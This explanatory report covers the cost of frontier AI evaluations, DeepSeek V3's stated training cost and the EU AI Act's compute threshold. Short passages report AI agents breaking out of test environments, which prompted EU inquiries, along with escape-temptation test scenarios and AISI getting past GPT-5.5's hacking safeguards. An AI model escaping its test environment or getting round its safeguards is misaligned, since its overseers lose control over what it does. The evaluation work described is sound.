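The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how a larger computing budget affects results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and the security company Irregular gave frontier models private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, both well above normal limits. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

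AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $60, a run that used all 50 million tokens would have cost $1.20 per million, which is between the two prices in the invented example. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to measure the success rates precisely.

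One way to choose a token budget is to calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is tiny, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for completing tasks, but it may be too small for a safety test, because a well-funded attacker might pay much more for one success.

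AISI extended the work to software, mathematics and healthcare in a briefing on 3 July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

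AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a 40-hour task would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model has already used as many as a billion tokens in one attempt, which would cost $400 to $4,000 at the example's prices.

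A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can make an evaluation greatly understate what a model can do. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, leading models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours. An evaluator who keeps the old 2.5-million-token limit to save money could report a task length one-seventh as long.

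According to Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of any fixed level of ability is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. A test that costs $400,000 today might cost $44,000 or less in a year with a newer model of equal ability. That doesn't help safety testers much, because they need to find new dangers before the models that pose them become cheap. Cottier guesses that thorough and timely testing of new models costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year".

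### Repeated attempts and early stopping

The number of attempts needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. If a model succeeds about half the time, 100 attempts give its success rate to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 400 attempts give it to within about 5. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

Ruling out a rare success takes even more attempts. If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time at a given task, an evaluator therefore needs about 300 straight failures. At the example's $40 to $400 per attempt, that costs $12,000 to $120,000 for a single task.

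AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test early when more attempts would add little information. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool recalculates the range of plausible scores as results come in. It ends the test once the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing; otherwise, the test runs to its planned length. It requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

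AISI tried the tool in nine settings that combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. It cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. If the same savings applied, the $400,000 test would cost between $12,000 and $172,000. But AISI used public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, where attempts are short. The saving also depends on how many attempts the evaluator planned, as AISI acknowledges, and an evaluator paying $400 per attempt is unlikely to plan hundreds of unnecessary ones.

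Other ways to cut costs are less suitable for safety tests. Researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. Hugging Face reports that, for agents, using only tasks that models have passed 30% to 70% of the time cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a safety evaluator needs to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold, which a ranking doesn't show. Selecting tasks by pass rate would also remove those that almost no model can do, which matter most.

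### People, hardware and secrets

Hardware can cost as much as tokens. In MLE-Bench, each attempt at a competition uses an Nvidia A10 GPU for 24 hours, so one attempt at each of the 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the hardware costs $2,700, about half the cost of the run.

Some tests need expensive material. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes EquiStamp, a company asked to build a harder hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Its head said such vulnerabilities can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, partly because governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid for them. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, more than the token bill for any test worked out above.

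Human comparison groups are another large expense. METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven research tasks. The chips for one pass by an agent cost at most $840. The experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost up to about $57,000. METR can reuse those results for every later model, so the cost per model falls over time unless the tasks become too easy for newer models.

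Expert red-teamers, who try to get a model to do things it should refuse, can work quickly. AISI found a way around the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that work costs $1,200. Showing that no way around the safeguards remains would cost much more. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test whether the final version worked.

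Trials with human volunteers measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't do otherwise. In 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in laboratory biology. They don't appear to have published its cost. If each participant had worked for 40 hours at $30 an hour, their pay would have come to about $184,000, before the cost of supervisors, laboratory space and materials.

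Precise estimates are expensive in this kind of trial too. If the 153 people were split evenly into two groups and about 20% of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 13 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 612 people and, if pay rose in proportion, about $734,000 in pay. An evaluator can repeat a rollout overnight, but repeating a trial takes months, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends.

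### Reconstructing one developer's bill

OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra could have cost anywhere from $27,000 to $2.7 million, counting only output tokens. Another way to estimate the cost is to start from the measured costs of other people's rollouts. This method also works for two counts that Anthropic gave for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Published count | At HAL's average ($1.84) | At AISI's average ($10) | At AISI's maximum ($60) |
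|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: 54,000 coding tasks | $99,000 | $540,000 | $3.2 million |
| Mythos 5.2: 1,800 scenarios that tempt it to escape | $3,300 | $18,000 | $108,000 |
| Mythos 5.2: 1,829 known vulnerabilities | $3,400 | $18,300 | $110,000 |

The highest figure in each row is 33 times the lowest, and the true figure could be outside that range. All three columns assume one attempt per task and use the prices that HAL and AISI paid for other models. If Anthropic gave Mythos ten attempts at each vulnerability, that row would run from $34,000 to $1.1 million. If OpenAI's simulation only replayed the last part of each coding task, even $99,000 could be too high.

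To narrow the range, an outsider would need the number of attempts and the tokens per attempt, split into new input, cached input and output. Knowing how many versions of the model the company tested would also help, since developers often test several before release. These figures would not show staff costs, which may well be the largest part of the total. Still, even at the highest figure in the table, these companies could afford to run such tests many times over.

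### Testers' budgets and deadlines

AISI's budget is public. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million sometimes quoted is the total for those four years. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a pledge of another £120 million. Spread over the three years to 2029/30, that would raise the budget to £100 million a year. AISI's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

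These budgets cover research and staff as well as tests. At $10 each, 10,000 of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs would cost $100,000, about a thousandth of its annual budget. Tokens become a serious expense only when an institute runs many long tests on many models, though a smaller tester reaches that point sooner. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for its computing budget in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. That would pay for 15,000 rollouts at $40 or 1,500 at $400.

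METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax filing. METR's list of its work includes three reports that year on particular models. Dividing total spending by three gives $2.7 million per report, but this is an upper limit because METR also spent money on research and on building tests.

Money has since become less of a constraint for METR than hiring. Its head, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited recruitment, given what AI companies were offering. No one listed in METR's 2024 filing earned more than about $275,000, while Cottier and colleagues assumed a typical figure of $330,000 for researchers at developers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* sought about $5 million for each of the organization's three main lines of work in 2026. By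 August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly nine times what it spent in 2024. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

Some testers also complained to Axios in July 2026 that developers now gave them days with a model instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection that limits how many tokens they can use per minute. The 1,000-rollout example needs 100 billion tokens, which would take about a week at 10 million tokens a minute and 35 days at 2 million, however much money the tester had. A small bill from an outside tester may therefore mean that the developer allowed too little access for a thorough test.

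Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, so donors have to cover the researchers' pay. If each researcher were paid $250,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 million a year for one company. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the industry hasn't settled who should pay if more companies host outside evaluators.

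### What compulsory tests would cost firms

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

Those figures are almost useless for estimating the cost of evaluating frontier models. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, and the upper estimate for verification is roughly the price of one PaperBench run. A better guess for a frontier developer starts from the cost model. The 1,000-rollout test would cost $40,000 to $400,000 at list prices, and four staff for three months, at $250,000 a year each, would add $250,000. The total would be about $300,000 to $650,000, excluding human trials and purchased vulnerabilities.

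Only part of what developers spend on safety evaluations would be a cost of regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic already run thousands of tests, so a legal duty to test would cost them only the extra testing and paperwork it required. A company that runs no such tests now would bear the whole cost. The burden would also be heavier for small developers, because a hacking test costs about as much for a company with few customers as for one with millions.

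### Evaluation and training costs compared

Few models have sourced figures for both training and evaluation costs. One is Meta's 2022 model OPT-175B, which cost about $1.98 million to train, according to Meta's logbook. Hugging Face reports that running HELM, a broad set of capability tests, on the largest open models of that time took about 4,200 GPU-hours, but doesn't give the chip type. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is $10,500, or 0.5% of the training cost. HELM was one benchmark and didn't test for today's dangers, so the percentage can't be applied to a 2026 model.

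Evaluating small models can cost more than training them. Researchers released 154 saved versions of each of the 16 Pythia models, and testing all of them may cost more than the pre-training did. In The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, one training run takes 12 H100-hours, but evaluating a new design means training it 80 times, or 960 H100-hours.

For Astra and Mythos, any percentage would be one guess divided by another.

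### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Developers sometimes describe their safety effort as a share of computing, without giving a dollar figure. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to research how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to this work over four years. The pledge was for research in general rather than evaluations specifically.

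In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Since several insiders agreed, this is good evidence that the team lacked computing power, but it doesn't show what share the team received.

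Even with complete records, the answer would depend on what the pledge meant. "Secured" could mean chips already running or chips under contract for later years. "20% over four years" could mean 20% of that computing every year, or 20% of one year's computing spread over four years, which is 5% a year.

The share was also based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was close to the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of that year, the pledge was for about 0.04 gigawatts, or 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had by the end of 2025. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have met it by counting a small part of its present computing power as safety research. To check that claim, an outsider would need the 2023 total, a log of chip-hours by project, and a rule for deciding which projects count.

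## Testing DeepSeek's stated training cost

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that did about as well on benchmarks as the leading American models of the time, and said it cost $5.576 million to train. DeepSeek published enough about the training run for outsiders to test that figure step by step.

### The claim and how people misread it

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost from hours of use on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 chip made for China. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, extending the model's context took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said that this covered only the "official training" and excluded earlier research and experiments.

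Early readers compared DeepSeek's stated cost for V3 with the final training runs of other models. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* cited the 30.84 million GPU-hours used for Llama 3.1 405B and concluded that someone could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and some reports, including TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, gave V3's cost as R1's. TechSpot also linked the claim to a one-day fall of $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each.

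Critics of the claim also made mistakes. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although DeepSeek had itself said that the figure excluded them. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* compared the $6 million training cost with an estimated $1.3 billion for all of DeepSeek's servers.

### First check: the arithmetic

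V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak.

The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gave 342 trillion, so DeepSeek's chips did useful arithmetic at the same rate as Meta's. V3 needed fewer hours because it required less than a tenth of the arithmetic, and DeepSeek's claim does not depend on unusually fast training.

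The parameter count is easy to confirm because DeepSeek released the weights. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies out the published dimensions and finds about 653 billion parameters in the "routed experts", the parts of the model that only some tokens pass through. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, or about 20 billion of those parameters, plus the roughly 17 billion that every token uses. That adds up to the stated 37 billion. (Willison counted 685 billion parameters in the download, probably because it includes a small extra module that predicts a second token ahead. Training that module took a little more arithmetic than the rule gives.)

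Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the token count, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic pointed out in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The weights don't show how much text the model was trained on. If DeepSeek had used 20 trillion tokens at the same speed, the run would have cost about $1.9 million more.

DeepSeek said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the stated total of 2.664 million, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from a processing speed instead of reading it from a log. A later paper by its engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It reported that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 180,200 chip-hours per trillion.

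This total leaves out the cluster's idle time. DeepSeek reported no training problems that forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but failed chips and cables can still halt training. If the cluster made progress 90% of the time, pre-training took 2.96 million GPU-hours, which adds about $0.6 million to the total.

### Second check: the cluster

Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation at 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 35% above almost entirely because they include attention, which brings the count to 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of six. Their other numbers are also consistent with each other. At 19.926 seconds per step, 272.8 billion tokens a day is 62.9 million tokens per step, or 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

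DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit. Epoch AI put utilisation at 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumed a slower version of the H800. The speed and percentage that Zhao and colleagues give imply a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same as the H100's, so 17% is the better figure. Even with its higher percentage, Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

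Communication between chips is the likely answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. For a deliberately pessimistic estimate, Epoch AI assumed that every token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, as 16-bit numbers, over the slower links between servers. Sending the tokens out would take 11 days of the run. Bringing the results back and repeating the exchange for the correction step could take longer than the 55 days of pre-training.

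DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting each token to four servers and sending the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers, which together cut Epoch AI's figure of 11 days to about three. It also wrote scheduling software that sends data while the chips compute. Zhao and colleagues found that chips spent 2.06 seconds of each step, or about 10%, waiting for their turn in the pipeline.

All of these measurements come from DeepSeek. They show that the stated speed is ordinary for this hardware, which makes it believable without an outside test.

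### Third check: the chips

The run needed 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, and none of the critics discussed here argues that DeepSeek had fewer. The best-known estimate of its fleet comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers and research.

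Amodei repeated the estimate but warned that nobody could be certain of it. The H100s are the most contentious part because American export rules have barred them from China since their release. He concluded that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, but noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. V3's training run didn't need H100s because it used H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023.

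A large chip fleet makes DeepSeek's claim possible but doesn't confirm it. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the stated run would have used 3% of that, so DeepSeek could have used ten times as many hours on V3 without needing more chips.

### Fourth check: the price

DeepSeek presented $2 an hour as an assumption, and it probably never paid a rental bill for the run. Its technical report refers to "our cluster", and Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

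$2 per GPU-hour is a reasonable market price. H100s rented for slightly more than that in late 2024, and an H800 should rent for no more than an H100 unless export controls had made it scarce in China. At the $1.50 to $3 range used earlier for GPT-4.5, the whole run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The amortised cost may well be lower. Suppose each chip cost $30,000, the H100 price used in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. With Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula and their multipliers for servers and networking, an H800 that had been on the market for one to two years would cost $1.16 to $1.60 an hour before electricity. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a general formula that predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, which implies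 a similar price of $1.16 an hour.

Buying the cluster would cost far more than the stated cost of the training run. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like theirs costs $4,390 per chip, so connecting 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, which alone is more than that. The chips would cost about another $61 million at $30,000 each.

### Which disagreements are about the same thing

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the product. Their own figures cover the whole company: more than $500 million spent on GPUs over its history, $1.6 billion of servers, and $944 million to operate them. These figures are compatible with a cost of $5.576 million for V3's final training run.

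| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | V3's final run at an assumed rental price | DeepSeek |
| $11–22 million | Pre-training experiments for V3, at $2 an hour | Calculated from Interconnects |
| About $500 million | One year of running DeepSeek | Interconnects |
| About $1 billion | Buying 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei |
| $1.6 billion | All of the company's servers | Patel and colleagues |

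The last two rows are probably consistent despite their different figures. Complete servers cost about 1.64 times as much as their chips in Cottier and colleagues' data, so $1 billion of chips implies about $1.6 billion of servers. The match doesn't confirm the fleet's size, because Amodei took the number of chips from reports of SemiAnalysis's work.

The estimate for experiments comes from Interconnects, which judged that they had probably used two to four times the compute of the reported run. Its author's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for one release, and a count of final runs would include only the last. DeepSeek's report describes at least one large experiment that the $5.576 million leaves out. To test 8-bit training, the company trained a model similar to its earlier V2 on about a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. If the test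 model used 21 billion parameters per token, as V2 does, the two runs together took about 8% as much arithmetic as training V3, and would have cost roughly $400,000 at V3's training speed.

Amodei's main objection concerns final runs. He accepted the $6 million for the sake of argument but rejected the comparison with American costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars, not billions, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3's lower ability accounted for another factor of about two, so a model eight times cheaper would have been normal. The $51 million estimated earlier for Sonnet would make V3 about nine times cheaper, which is close to his trend and far below fifty times. Amodei runs a competitor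 and was arguing for tighter export controls, but his numbers here fit the outside estimates.

Epoch AI examined DeepSeek's stated training cost and found no evidence that the company had understated it. Epoch attributed V3's lead over Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute, to better architecture and possibly better data. That explanation is plausible, so V3's benchmark scores can't show whether DeepSeek used more compute than it reported.

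### R1 and V4

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, because the amount of computing needed would have revealed a larger fleet. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* and reported a training cost of $294,000. At $2 per H800-hour, that is 147,000 hours. The figure covers the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

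Epoch AI had estimated the same extra training at about $1 million in January 2025. It knew from DeepSeek's first R1 paper that reinforcement learning had taken about 8,000 steps, with answers averaging around 4,000 tokens. It had to guess the number of answers per step, so it used the figures from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. These numbers give about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the first phase of training.

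At V3's pre-training speed, 147,000 hours would produce only 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the *Nature* figure is complete, DeepSeek must have used less than a third as many answers as Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI had called that assumption its largest uncertainty, so the lower figure is credible. The lower figure also weakens the argument that DeepSeek was hiding a very expensive process, at least for the runs that led directly to R1.

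DeepSeek has since become less open about cost. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash. Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. But the paper's introduction has no cost table like V3's, and its table of contents, unlike V3's, lists no section on the computing cluster.

The first check still works. The rule of six gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. If DeepSeek had trained Pro on H800s at V3's speed, pre-training would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The other three checks need a chip type, a cluster size or a number of hours.

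Post-training makes that $16 million even less reliable as a total. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. V3's post-training took only 5,000 hours, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of V4's.

### What passing the checks proves

V3's figure passes all four checks. A company with DeepSeek's resources could have trained a model of this size on 14.8 trillion tokens in the stated GPU-hours, and $2 per GPU-hour is a fair price. This is good evidence that the claim was technically possible, but much weaker evidence that the run happened exactly as described, because the token count, speed and cluster size all come from DeepSeek. A company could make up a consistent set of numbers by choosing a token count and calculating the rest to match.

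The numbers can also be true and leave out much of the work. DeepSeek's statement that it never went back to an earlier version covers the successful run. An abandoned first attempt would count as prior research, so it would be left out. The 5,000 hours for post-training don't include training the early R1 model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to teach V3. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of the training data came from OpenAI's models, which Interconnects considered hard to prove. If they were right, DeepSeek paid at most the price of the tokens, while OpenAI paid to train the models that generated them.

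Different records would settle each of these points.

| Gap | Possible effect on V3's cost | Record that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | $1.9 million more if it was 20 trillion | Training logs showing the batch size at every step |
| Idle time | $0.6 million more if a tenth of the time was lost | The cluster's job log, with start and stop times |
| Hourly price | A total of $4.2–8.4 million at $1.50–$3 | Purchase invoices, depreciation schedule and power bills |
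| Experiments and abandoned runs | $11–22 million more, on Interconnects' estimate | Job logs for every cluster, back to the start of the project |
| Data from DeepSeek's own models | About $0.3 million more if the early R1 cost as much as the final one | Records of which model wrote which data, and its chip-hours |
| Data from other companies' models | Unknown | Payment records and the other company's usage logs |

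The job logs would be the most useful of these, because they show both idle time and experiments. But each log covers only certain machines, and Patel and colleagues describe chips spread over several places and shared with a hedge fund. An auditor would also need an inventory of all the chips to be sure the logs included every cluster.

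## Figures that regulators can demand

DeepSeek's job logs would settle most of the open questions about V3, but outsiders have no right to see them. Regulators are starting to gain rights to see such records. The European Union can already demand documents about how a company trained a model, and several American states have passed laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Each law defines training compute differently, so one model can have several correct totals.

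### The EU's threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer has to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, since it must reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If it is under, the developer must keep tracking the total, even after release, because further training of the same model adds to it. A developer over the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its extra duties continue while the Commission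 decides. These include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attackers.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as parameter count and dataset size. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria.

Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the number of parameters, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. Those are most of the inputs that outsiders have to guess, but developers don't have to publish them. The annex doesn't require developers to state the cost in dollars.

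The threshold may change. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, and LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the European Commission's priorities for 2026. However, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

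### What counts towards the total

The guidelines describe the same two methods that outsiders use to estimate training compute, but a developer may use another if it is accurate enough. The hardware method starts from the number of chips and how long they run. For ordinary language models, the architecture method simplifies to the rule of six, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six.

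The hardware method's accuracy depends on its utilisation figure. In one of the Commission's own examples, an image model took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10²³ FLOP, the level above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below that level.

The rule for what to include is that developers should count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities.

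| Activity | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
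| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

This total is larger than the arithmetic of the final training run and smaller than R&D compute. For GPT-6 Astra, it includes the computing that older GPT models used to write private training data but excludes the computing that trained those older models, a choice that would otherwise be a matter of convention. Because the total excludes evaluations, it contains no information about safety spending.

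The exclusion for distillation leaves a large gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and never releases it. The company then uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens to help train a smaller 50-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴. The released model's total of 8 × 10²⁴ is under the threshold, although it owes many of its abilities to a training run that used twenty times the threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to know about it.

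### A model near the line

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a close case, with training compute estimated by the rule of six at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold.

The Commission requires an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore report in good faith that its model was under the 10²⁵ threshold when it was as much as a quarter over. The margin doesn't change the threshold, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁵ has to notify the Commission even though the true value might be below 10²⁵.

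V4 Pro probably belongs above the 10²⁵ FLOP line, because the 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure covers only pre-training. It would reach the line with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what a model of its size would use to generate 3 trillion tokens of practice answers. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 used more than half that amount. DeepSeek gave V4 far more elaborate post-training than V3, which could easily account for the missing 3%.

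The permitted 30% error matters only for reported figures between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would exceed the threshold even if Meta's figure were 30% too high. The hardware and architecture estimates for Llama differed by 18%, so a developer within that range could get one result on each side of the threshold and report the lower one while staying within the permitted error. It would have to document its assumptions, so an inspector could later ask why it chose that method.

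### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably closer to the events, since his firm represents AI companies in these matters. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training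 data. The Mondaq article lists no question about training compute.

In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken out of test environments and which of these incidents had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports but that she still lacked an overall picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and thought the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report is of limited use if the company hasn't kept track of the figures, whether they are for incidents or chip-hours.

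In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself.

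These cases may decide how early in development the Commission can investigate. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers the break-outs. But a Commission official argued that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. If the experts are right, a developer might also refuse to hand over records of failed runs and unreleased models, whose costs outsiders find hardest to estimate.

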